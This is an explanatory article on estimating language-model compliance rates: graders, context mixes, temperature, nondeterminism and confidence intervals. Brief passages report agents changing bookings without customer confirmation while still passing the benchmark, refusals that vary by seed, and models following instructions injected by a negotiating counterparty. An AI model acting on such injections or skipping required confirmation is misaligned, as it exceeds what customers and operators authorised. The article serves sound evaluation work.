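# Forecasting how often a language model will comply with an instruction

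## What a compliance rate measures

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The software around it picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the output is complete. The model thus defines a probability distribution over whole outputs, and two runs on the same prompt can produce different ones. If the prompt contains an instruction, one output may comply with it while another does not. Companies that let a model act on customers' accounts need to estimate, before the system goes live, how often it will comply.

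*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. It includes tasks in which a language model acts as an airline's customer-service agent and a second model plays the customer. The agent can call tools, which are functions that read or change the booking database, and it works under a written policy. Before it changes a booking, the agent must "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes) to proceed". The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) contains the same rule, and *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) puts it into the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

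### One prompt, one configuration, one grader

Take one exact prompt x, and let y be an output that the model might produce for it. A grader (a program, another model or a person) inspects y and returns r(x, y) = 1 if the output satisfies the instruction according to a stated check, and 0 if it does not. The compliance probability is the chance that one fresh output complies:

p(x) = Pr[r(x, y) = 1], with y drawn from the model's distribution of outputs for x.

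Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, define the same quantity as ρ. They point out that for a fixed prompt, ρ is a fixed number that nobody knows exactly. Only the outcomes vary between trials (independent runs of the prompt). In the airline's case, a trial is usually a whole episode, from the customer's greeting to the end of the chat, so y includes the tool calls and the customer's replies, and the randomness of those replies also affects p(x).

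It is tempting to treat p(x) as a property of the model. It belongs just as much to the configuration, meaning everything that stays fixed during the measurement: the model version, the system prompt, the tools, the decoding settings (the rules for picking tokens) and the serving software. Yao and colleagues showed how much one of these can matter when they deleted the policy from the system prompt and ran the airline tasks again. OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 33.2% of tasks solved to 10.8%. The older GPT-3.5 barely moved, from 10.8% to 9.6%, presumably because it had made little use of the policy in the first place. (Compliance here means solving the task, which is a broader thing than asking for confirmation.)

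The grader matters as much and is easier to overlook. The τ-bench grader checks that the booking database at the end of the episode matches the one correct final state, and that the agent's messages contain certain required facts. It does not check whether the customer said "yes", so, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, an agent can act without confirmation, break the policy, and still score a success. The airline could therefore learn almost nothing about compliance with its confirmation rule from this benchmark's success rate.

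Two ways of grading the same runs can give very different rates. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) ran three models on τ-bench, with four trials per task, and scored every run twice. The first score was the benchmark's own success check. The second also required the run to pass six further checks, including whether the agent's actions followed the policy and whether it reported data truthfully. On the airline tasks, the stricter score lowered OpenAI's GPT-5 from 0.60 to 0.44 and Mistral-Large-3 from 0.40 to 0.09. On the retail tasks, Mistral-Large-3 led Kimi-K2-Thinking by 0.68 to 0.61 on the benchmark's score but trailed it by 0.16 to 0.27 on the stricter one.

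The strict grader was also a language model (GPT-5 again), and when Cao and colleagues checked 150 of its verdicts by hand, they confirmed 134. That is accurate enough to establish gaps of 16 points or more, but not to establish that an assistant complies 99 times in 100, because the grader's errors would outnumber the failures it was supposed to count.

Even when the rule is settled, someone has to decide what counts as following it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translates the airline's confirmation rule into code that accepts a confirmation anywhere in the customer's earlier messages, without tying it to the latest turn or to a particular reservation. Suppose a customer says yes to a cabin upgrade and then asks what an extra bag would cost, and the assistant adds the bag at once. The coded check would pass this, but a grader that requires a yes to that specific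 change would fail it. The two graders have different values of p(x) for the same sentence of policy, and neither reading is obviously wrong.

Sometimes an instruction has two readings. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited the airline tasks in τ²-Bench and found that seven of the 50 depend on points that the policy leaves ambiguous or doesn't address. In one, the policy provides for compensation after the agent has confirmed the facts and changed or cancelled the booking. The models treated the change or cancellation as a precondition and withheld compensation. All twelve runs failed because the answer key used the more lenient reading. The compliance rate of zero on that task reflects a disagreement with the annotator about what a sentence in the policy means.

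The airline's check therefore has to be spelled out. For example, an episode passes only if, before every tool call that alters a booking, the assistant has listed the details of that change and the customer has said yes to it. The check must also specify whether episodes without a change count, because an assistant that never changes a booking complies trivially. If they do count, an unhelpful assistant will have a high compliance rate.

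### From one prompt to a mix of contexts

No airline serves a single prompt. Its assistant will have to follow the rule across a context distribution, the mix of prompts, conversations and tool states that actually come up, each with its own p(x). The compliance rate μ is the average of p(x) over that distribution, with each context weighted by how often it occurs. The spread across prompts, τ², is the variance of p(x) from prompt to prompt. (The Greek letter in the names of the benchmarks has nothing to do with this variance.)

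Milletarì and Kundu give the smallest possible example. A population contains two tasks. The first turns up with probability 0.75, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2; the second turns up with probability 0.25, and the agent succeeds with probability 0.8. The rate is

μ = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35.

In an invented version of the airline example, three quarters of the customers are in a hurry and press for an immediate change, and the assistant asks them for confirmation 20% of the time. The rest are patient, and it asks them 80% of the time. The compliance rate is 35% overall, but not for either group. The variance across customers is τ² = 0.75 × 0.15² + 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.0675, so the standard deviation is about 0.26, not much smaller than the rate itself.

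If the weights are swapped so that three quarters of the customers are patient, the rate rises by 30 points to 0.65, even though the model, the policy and the grader are the same. A compliance rate is therefore incomplete without a stated context distribution, much as it is without a stated check.

To forecast compliance in one conversation drawn at random from the mix, the airline needs only μ. The chance of compliance is 0.35 whether the customers fall into two very different groups or the assistant treats everyone alike. The spread matters when the airline wants a forecast for a particular kind of customer, or for the same request repeated many times.

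The spread is also harder to measure than the average. In Cao's audit, GPT-5 passed some of the seven ambiguous tasks in none of four trials and another in all four. Some of this apparent variation is luck, because a task with p(x) = 0.5 will produce four passes or four failures in one of every eight sets of four trials, on average. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks at least 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo to get reliable success rates for individual tasks.

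### Four forecasts

Someone who asks "Will it follow the instruction?" could want any of at least four different numbers. Here are four for the two groups of customers, treating each group as a single prompt.

| Forecast | Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The next reply to this prompt | p(x) | 0.2 or 0.8, depending on the prompt |
| Ten compliant replies in a row to the more favourable prompt | p(x)¹⁰ | about 0.11 |
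| The worst case among the prompts | the smallest p(x) | 0.2 |
| The average over contexts not yet seen | μ for the new mix | 0.35 if the mix stays the same, 0.65 if the weights swap |

Someone who knows which prompt is coming should forecast from p(x) for that prompt and ignore the average. Repeated trials of the exact prompt under the exact configuration are the best evidence, and a large benchmark is a poor substitute.

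A model is much less likely to comply in every one of several trials than in a single trial. If a prompt gets compliance four times in five and the trials are independent, it will get compliance in all ten of a set of ten trials about one time in nine. Benchmarks report this as pass^k, the chance that all k trials of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks.

The average compliance rate does not determine the worst case. An assistant with a rate of 0.99 might never ask for confirmation in one context out of a hundred. A customer who discovers that context and profits from it will use it more often than the 1% assumed in the context distribution. The worst case also depends on how many prompts are considered, because adding prompts to a set can lower the minimum rate but never raise it.

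Milletarì and Kundu distinguish the mean of a fixed benchmark from the mean of the wider population of tasks. More trials can estimate the benchmark's mean to any precision, but even a tester who knew p(x) exactly for every task in the benchmark would remain uncertain about tasks outside it. Their method for quantifying this uncertainty treats the benchmark tasks as independent draws from the population. They state that this is an assumption and that more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix. For example, researchers wrote the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench so that each would have exactly one correct outcome. This makes the tasks easy to grade, but it gives no reason to think they resemble what actual airline customers ask for.

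### What an IFEval score estimates

IFEval is a widely used source of compliance figures. Zhou, Lu and colleagues built it around 25 types of instruction that a short program can check (*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, 2023), such as writing a minimum number of words, avoiding commas, putting the whole output in JSON (a structured data format), or ending with a given phrase. They made 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a base request, using a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and then editing the results by hand.

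A grading program always gives the same response the same verdict, but that verdict can be wrong. Suppose an instruction asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts that sentence in bold. A plain text comparison would fail the response because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore has two scores. The strict score checks the response as it stands. The loose score checks eight versions of it, covering every combination of keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line, and passes the response if any version passes. This accepts the bolded sentence, but it can also pass a response that breaks the instruction, such as one that exceeds a word limit until its first line is removed.

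The second choice is whether to count prompts, where a response must follow every instruction in the prompt, or to count instructions one by one. On the same responses, GPT-4 scored 76.9% by the strict count of prompts and 85.4% by the loose count of instructions. For the weaker PaLM 2 Small, the figures were 43.1% and 59.1%. Anyone who quotes a model's "IFEval score" has to state which of the four scores they mean (strict or loose, by prompt or by instruction).

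The score by prompts estimates the equally weighted average of p(x) over those 541 prompts, under one configuration and one grader. With one response per prompt, it gives no usable information about how p(x) varies across prompts. A score of 77% could come from a model that always obeys 77% of the prompts and never obeys the others, or from a model that obeys every prompt with probability 0.77. The difference matters greatly to someone who plans to send the same prompt a thousand times, and only repeated trials would reveal it.

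A high average also doesn't guarantee that a model will comply with close variants of the test prompts. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9% on IFEval. They then gave each of the 541 test cases ten closely related prompts and counted a case as passed only if the model satisfied all ten. The score fell by 18.3% of its value, to about 78%. Part of such a drop is unavoidable, because a model is less likely to satisfy ten prompts than one, even when every prompt has the same p(x).

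Because scores are near the ceiling, researchers have turned to harder tests of the same type. IFBench, which *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses alongside IFEval, has 58 types of constraint, each with its own checking function. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) contrasts such benchmarks with those that use a language model as judge, and lists scale and reproducibility as the advantages of checking by program. But programs are limited in what they can check. IFEval's tasks are single exchanges with constraints on the form of the text, whereas the airline's rule concerns the order of events in a long conversation, and somebody still has to decide whether "sure, whatever" is an explicit yes.

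## Why the same prompt gives different results

An airline's assistant can ask for confirmation in one run and skip it in the next, even when the system prompt and the conversation so far are identical. Most of this variation comes from a random choice that the software is designed to make at every token. A smaller part comes from rounding in the arithmetic and remains even with the random choice switched off.

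### From scores to tokens

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calculates the probability of a whole output by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The compliance probability p(x) is the sum of these products over all outputs that the grader would pass.

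Temperature enters before the softmax. The software divides every score z by a number T, so that

Pr(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Suppose a customer has asked to move a flight to Friday, and the model's reply can start with only one of two tokens, "Before" or "Done". "Before" leads to "Before I change this, please confirm", and "Done" leads to a reply telling the customer that the flight has been moved.

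| First token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Before" | 2 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| "Done" | 1 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. As T approaches 0, the probability of "Before" approaches 1. By convention, "temperature 0" means greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the token with the highest score.

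Whether a reply complies can depend almost entirely on its first token, even if the reply is hundreds of tokens long, because every later token is conditional on the first. Suppose replies starting with "Before" comply 95% of the time and replies starting with "Done" comply 5% of the time. Then p(x) is 0.73 × 0.95 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 0.71, at T = 1, and about 0.84 at T = 0.5. (This holds the 95% and 5% rates fixed, although temperature would change them too.) If "Done" had the higher score instead, lowering the temperature in the same way would reduce p(x) from 0.29 to 0.16, so a lower temperature doesn't always increase compliance.

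### What a seed fixes

The random choices come from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but depends only on a starting number called the seed. If the scores are exactly the same, the same seed produces the same output at any temperature. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the serving program SGLang lets a user attach a seed to each request and computes its random numbers from that seed.

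Fixing the seed is useful for debugging, but it doesn't make the run representative. A tester who runs one prompt a hundred times with the same seed on a perfectly repeatable system has done only one trial, so estimating p(x) requires different seeds.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary with the random seed and temperature. He gave 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five seeds each, and had another language model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. At temperature 1, the five seeds disagreed about the label on 12.6% to 23.6% of the prompts, depending on the model. These figures understate how many prompts can get different labels, because if a model refuses a request with probability 0.98, five runs will all be refusals about nine times in ten.

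The disagreement varied widely by topic. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses shared a label. Of 112 prompts about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. He sorted the prompts by keyword, so the categories are rough, but the pattern makes sense because reproducing a copyrighted passage is less clearly harmful than self-harm.

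Between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts changed label even at temperature 0. The labelling model caused some of these changes, including at least 9 of the 81 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and Larsen attributes the rest to the arithmetic.

### What temperature 0 measures

Testers often set the temperature to 0, hoping to remove chance from the result. If the deployed system will sample at temperature 1, this doesn't measure how often it will comply. Greedy decoding follows a single path, which the grader scores as 1 or 0. For example, if the opening "Before" has probability 0.4 and leads to compliance, while six other openings have probability 0.1 each and lead to violations, the greedy run always complies, although p(x), the probability of compliance at temperature 1, is 0.4. If the 0.4 opening led to a violation and the other six to compliance, the greedy run would never comply, although p(x) would be 0.6.

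*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, does not guarantee the most probable sequence, though people usually use its output as a stand-in for that sequence. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with 0.4, and the best continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding then produces a sequence with probability 0.30 and misses one with 0.36. The greedy output is also typically rare under sampling. Even if the top token had probability 0.9 at every step, a sampled output would match the greedy one for 100 tokens only about once in 38,000 runs.

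Temperature 0 is the right setting for testing a system that will run at temperature 0, since the decoding settings are part of the configuration. For each exact prompt, p(x) should then be either 0 or 1, and all the variation should be between prompts. In practice, some variation remains between runs of the same prompt.

### Why temperature 0 is still not repeatable

Computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits after each operation, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ gives 10²⁰, because rounding removes the 0.1, and adding −10²⁰ then gives 0. If the two large numbers are added first, the total is 0.1.

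The computation that produces a language model's scores normally contains no step whose result depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) argues that this makes a common explanation for varying results mostly wrong for language models. According to that explanation, results vary because a GPU does many additions in parallel, in an order set by when each core finishes. In the paper's test, the same matrix multiplication gave exactly the same result all 1,000 times it was run on a GPU.

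They attribute the differences to batching, in which a server groups requests that arrive together and processes them at the same time. GPU routines called kernels split long sums into pieces, and to run faster they split them differently for different batch sizes. Batch size depends on traffic, so the airline's request can get slightly different scores on a busy afternoon than at night, even though the server would return identical results if it received exactly the same set of requests again.

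A tiny change in the scores can change the output only when two tokens are nearly tied, but a long output offers many chances for a near-tie. Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different outputs of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". A grader that required "Queens" at that point would have measured a compliance rate of 99.2%, although temperature 0 is supposed to yield 0% or 100%. That figure depends on the server's traffic as well as on the model, and a tester who uses a hosted model cannot control other users' traffic.

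Outputs diverge quickly after the first difference. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests through Llama-3.1-8B one at a time and then alongside other traffic. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first mismatch, and almost none matched between the first and second. They compared tokens position by position, so one extra word is enough to break the match. The mismatches show that the wording changed, but not that the outputs would have received different grades.

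To fix this, He and Thinking Machines Lab propose batch-invariant kernels, which add up the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman outputs were identical. But an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds to produce 1,000 short outputs with the new kernels, or 42 after some improvement, compared with 26 seconds on ordinary software. LMSYS later reported that batch-invariant mode slowed SGLang by 34.35% on average, and recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

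Gond and colleagues object that a single request needing repeatable output slows every request in its batch. In their measurement, 11 ordinary requests ran at 931 tokens per second together, and the rate fell to about 415 when one of them required deterministic output. Their alternative generates tokens at normal speed, recomputes them in batches of a fixed shape, and goes back to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests never had to go back.

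Neither method removes sampling randomness. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a seed controls the random choice of tokens, while batch-invariant serving addresses variation in the arithmetic. *DiFR* (2025) notes that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only while the model, software and device stay the same. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, the other requests in the batch can affect which parts are used.

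Repeatability is of limited help in forecasting compliance. If a prompt always produces the same output, a thousand runs give no more information about p(x) than one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats rounding differences as small shifts in the token probabilities, so they could also affect outputs sampled above temperature 0. If the production server has such variation, the tests should include it.

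### How far the differences carry in agent runs

Small differences can grow more during an agent's run, because a changed word can lead to a different tool call, whose result becomes part of the next prompt. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured this effect on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in real software. The agent succeeds if its fix passes unit tests, so the score, as in τ-bench, measures task success and not obedience to a rule.

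One study ran three models under two scaffolds (the programs that pass the model its task and carry out its tool calls), at both a recommended temperature and 0. Each of the 12 configurations got ten full runs, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Someone who ran the benchmark only once could have reported any score between the worst and the best.

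Scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 in every case. The paper's abstract mentions standard deviations above 1.5 points "even at temperature 0", which is true of three of the six configurations at that setting. Across all six, the standard deviations ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points. Ten runs are too few to rank such similar figures, but enough to show that the variation remains.

These fluctuations are in an average over 500 tasks, and results on a single task can be much less predictable. DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding agents, solved 31.4% of the tasks at temperature 1 under the simpler scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. If every task had a 31.4% chance of success, the standard deviation would be about 2.1 points. The lower figure suggests that the model solves many tasks either nearly always or nearly never, and that chance mostly affects the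 results on the rest.

The same model solved only 20.4% at temperature 0. Under the other scaffold, its score fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Testing at temperature 0 to avoid noise would have underestimated its performance at temperature 1 by 11 to 15 points, far more than the noise itself. Devstral-2, a larger coding model, scored 63.5% and 63.8% under the simpler scaffold, but its recommended temperature is 0.2, so the two settings barely differed.

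Bjarnason and colleagues also found that two runs of the same task typically first differ within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. In one task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens, after which one continued "Let me search for" and the other "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

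The example can't establish that token 94 decided the outcome, because hundreds of later choices also differed, and many pairs of runs that separate early must still end with the same grade. Testing this would require restarting the agent many times from each of the two versions of token 94 and comparing the success rates. The early split does show that a temperature of 0 keeps hardly any of the trajectory the same across runs.

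### Why some rates move more than others

The same runs can produce a stable headline score and an unstable compliance rate. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model negotiates refunds, bills and sales for a simulated person. The headline score, faithful success, requires the correct outcome and no breach of the person's limits, permissions or confidences. Injection compliance is the share of episodes in which the model fails by following an instruction that the other side inserted into its message.

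Liu ran the model Qwen3.5-9B on three seeds. Faithful success came out at 30%, 30% and 29%. Injection compliance was 57%, 46% and 47%.

The main reason is the number of episodes used to measure each rate. For n independent episodes that each comply with probability p, the standard deviation of the measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Faithful success is measured on all 1,435 scenarios, so its standard deviation is about 1.2 points when p is near 0.3. Only one in seven scenarios contains an injected instruction, so a rate measured on those scenarios uses at most 205 episodes, and its standard deviation is about 3.5 points when p is near 0.5. Two single runs will often differ by five points or more on such a rate by chance.

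An eleven-point spread is still large, since three runs of 205 independent episodes would differ by at least that much less than one time in ten. The rate counts only episodes in which the other side delivered the injection, so the true denominator may be smaller than 205. Liu also used the same seed schedule in every episode, which could make outcomes within a run correlated, so that they carry less information than the same number of independent episodes.

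The choice of seed affects how effective a fix looks. Liu tested a guard in the agent's code that blocks unauthorised commitments, and injection compliance fell from 57% to 35%. The other two seeds had starting rates of 46% and 47%, and measured from those, the drop is only about half as large. Adding a checklist of the agent's duties to its prompt lowered compliance to 20%, a large drop from any of the three starting rates.

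## Estimating the rate from a limited number of trials

Suppose the airline replays one conversation 20 times up to the customer's request to move a flight, and the assistant asks for confirmation in 19 of the runs. The measured rate is 95%, but another 20 runs could easily give 18 or 20 successes. The airline needs to know which values of p(x) are consistent with 19 successes in 20 runs.

### One prompt, n trials

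If the trials are independent and each complies with probability p, the number of successes S follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(S = s) = [n! / (s!(n − s)!)] pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ.

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true p in about 95% of repeated experiments. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval is calculated from the binomial formula. For 19 successes in 20 trials, its lower end is the p at which 19 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the p at which 19 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. This interval runs from 75.1% to 99.9%, so the result can't distinguish an assistant that skips the confirmation in about one run in four from one that skips it in about one in a thousand.

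The formula most people learn first is p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the measured rate. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a normal curve. Here it gives an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%.

This approximation fails near 100% for two reasons. The distribution of S is lopsided there, because S can't exceed n, while the normal curve is symmetric. The formula also calculates the standard error from the measured rate, so a test without failures gets an interval of zero width. If the true p is 0.99, a test of 20 trials will have no failures 82% of the time, so the 95% interval will contain p only 18% of the time, rising to only 63% with 100 trials.

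Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated results. Even with 100 trials, the normal 95% interval captured the true rate only 92.5% of the time. This shortfall is smaller than the one above because they drew the true rates evenly from 0 to 1, so few were near either end. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also produced intervals that captured the true rate too rarely. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

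The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error at each candidate p. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n). When p = 0.99 and n = 20, it contains the true rate 98% of the time. The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of a Beta(S + ½, n − S + ½) distribution, except that its upper end is 100% when there are no failures.

| Method | 19 successes in 20 | 300 successes in 300 |
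|---|---|---|
| Exact | 75.1% to 99.9% | 98.8% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 98.7% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 78.9% to 99.5% | 99.2% to 100% |
| Normal approximation | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |

After 300 trials without a failure, the airline mostly wants to know how high the failure rate could still be. If each trial fails with probability q, the chance of n clean trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because −ln 0.05 is about 3. This is the rule of three: with no failures in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 300 trials the bound is 1%. (The exact interval in the table allows 1.2% because it reserves half of its 5% error for the other end.)

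The rule helps in planning how many trials to run. Showing that an assistant fails less than once in a thousand runs takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the airline would then need around 4,700 trials in total. Forecasting rates far below 3/n requires extrapolating from data more detailed than a count of passes and failures.

### Starting from a prior

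A Bayesian estimate begins with a prior, a distribution that describes what the tester believes about the compliance rate p before the trials. If the prior is Beta(α, β), the updated distribution, or posterior, after S successes in n trials is Beta(α + S, β + n − S). The prior acts like α earlier successes and β earlier failures. Bowyer and colleagues use α = β = 1, which treats all rates as equally likely. With this prior, 19 successes in 20 trials give a posterior mean of 20/22, or 90.9%, and the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 76.2% to 98.8%.

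The posterior mean of the failure rate is also the probability that the next trial fails. With the same prior, it is 1/302 after 300 trials without a failure. This is a more useful forecast than the observed failure rate of zero. It differs from the upper bound of 1%, which describes how high the underlying failure rate could plausibly be.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) lets testers include older evidence in the prior, such as results from a previous version of the model. Testers then need fewer new trials if the versions behave alike, but if they don't, the old results can hide a change. Suppose the old model complied in 95 of 100 trials and the new one complies in 10 of 20. Counting all the trials equally puts the new model's rate at about 87%, although its own results suggest 50%. Bowyer and colleagues avoid informative priors because the information needed to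 choose a good one is usually missing or unreliable.

A prior that looks harmless for one prompt can also be a strong assumption about the average over many. Hariri and colleagues' default method puts a separate uniform prior on the success rate of every question and averages the posterior means. They designed it for ranking models, and it always produces the same ranking as the plain average. But if a model passes all 500 prompts in a test with one trial each, every prompt's posterior mean is 2/3, so the method estimates the overall rate at 67%, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Together, 500 independent uniform priors imply that the average is almost certainly close to one half, and one trial per prompt is too little data to outweigh that assumption.

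Someone who wants the rate itself should put the prior on what the prompts have in common. Bowyer and colleagues do this for groups of related questions, with one prior on the overall rate and another on how much the groups differ. In their simulations of grouped questions, only this model's intervals had the right coverage at every sample size. (They had generated the data from the same model, which gave it an advantage.)

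### Many prompts

To estimate the compliance rate μ, the airline has to draw prompts from the context distribution. Suppose it draws M of them independently and runs N trials on each. Its estimate μ̂ is the average of the M measured rates.

For one prompt with compliance probability p, the measured rate varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/N. The value of p itself varies from prompt to prompt with variance τ². By the law of total variance, these two contributions add up, and averaging over M independent prompts divides the sum by M:

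Var(μ̂) = (τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/N) / M.

Milletarì and Kundu derive this formula for agents, and Miller (2024) derives it for question-and-answer tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Adding trials per prompt shrinks only the second term, while adding prompts shrinks both.

Take μ = 0.9 and τ² = 0.04. Since E[p(1 − p)] = μ(1 − μ) − τ², the second term is 0.05/N.

| Prompts (M) | Trials per prompt (N) | Total calls | Standard error |
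|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.028 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 0.013 |

Running ten times as many trials on the same 50 prompts barely reduces the standard error, because even unlimited trials would leave it at √(0.04/50), or 0.028. Spreading the original 500 calls over 500 prompts cuts the error by more than half. For a fixed total of T calls, the variance is (Nτ² + E[p(1 − p)])/T, which is smallest with one trial per prompt (N = 1). *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same allocation for a different statistic, assuming that new prompts cost nothing.

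With one trial per prompt, the variance reduces to μ(1 − μ)/M, no matter how much p(x) varies across prompts. The binomial intervals and the rule of three then apply to μ as they did to p(x). If 300 independently drawn conversations, each run once, produce no violations, the 95% upper bound on the average failure rate is about 1%. Running a single conversation 300 times without a violation would bound the failure rate only for that conversation.

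A common mistake is to pool repeated trials as if each had come from a new prompt. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 trials of each, Milletarì and Kundu got an average of 0.48 with a standard error of 0.073. Treating the 400 outcomes as independent gave the same average but a standard error of 0.025, about a third as large. To avoid this mistake, a forecaster can compute one rate per prompt, take the standard deviation of those rates, and divide it by √M. The result includes both terms of the formula without estimating them separately.

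Lowering the temperature to 0 removes the variance within questions but can increase the variance between them. In Miller's example, the probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and lowering the temperature to 0 triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. When a single token decides the result, Miller suggests recording the probability the model assigns to that token, which removes the variance within questions without changing the temperature.

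### When to repeat a prompt anyway

Repeating a prompt is useful because that prompt may matter in its own right, for example if half the airline's customers press the same "change my flight" button and so send the same opening message. Repeats are also the only direct way to estimate τ², which is needed to estimate the chance that every trial of one prompt succeeds. The uncertainty in that chance requires separate formulas.

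Two sets of questions can have similar average scores but differ greatly in how much results vary within and between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, compares two sets of reasoning questions on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On questions about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, but their results varied more from one question to the next. On questions about logical fallacies, their answers to the same question varied more.

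If the prompts in the test are the only ones of interest, the τ² term disappears and the variance is E[p(1 − p)]/(MN). In the example above, the standard error for 50 prompts is then 0.010 with 10 trials each and 0.003 with 100 trials each. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions.

To compare two system prompts, the airline can test both on the same conversations and average the differences in their results. Miller shows that this cancels out the difficulty shared by both prompts, so randomness within each conversation makes up more of the remaining error. This explains why Bjarnason and colleagues recommend several runs per task, especially when an improvement is small, even though new tasks are more useful than repeated runs for estimating a single rate. If single runs on a fixed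 set of tasks have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the average of ten runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points.

Finally, new prompts cost money. Someone has to write an airline conversation, set up its booking database and check the result. If a new prompt costs c times as much as one trial, minimising the variance for a fixed budget gives

N = √(c · E[p(1 − p)] / τ²).

With the numbers used above and c = 20, the best choice is five trials per prompt. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) estimated the ratio of the two variances at 0.28 for tests of code generation, where compliance means solving the problem. At that ratio, repetition is worthwhile only when a problem takes more resources than about 3.5 generations, and even infinitely many runs per problem would give an interval only about 12% narrower than one run would.

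Once the supply of new prompts runs out, existing ones can be reworded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) measured the sources of variance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and traced about 80% of the variance to differences between questions. Its procedure therefore uses all the available questions before trying alternative wordings.

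### Related prompts are worth less

The variance formula assumes that the tester drew the prompts independently. But testers often write ten conversations and make ten versions of each by changing the names, dates and destinations. An assistant that skips the confirmation in one version will probably skip it in most of the others, so the 100 prompts provide much less information than 100 unrelated ones would.

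For groups of m prompts each, the variance of the average grows by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

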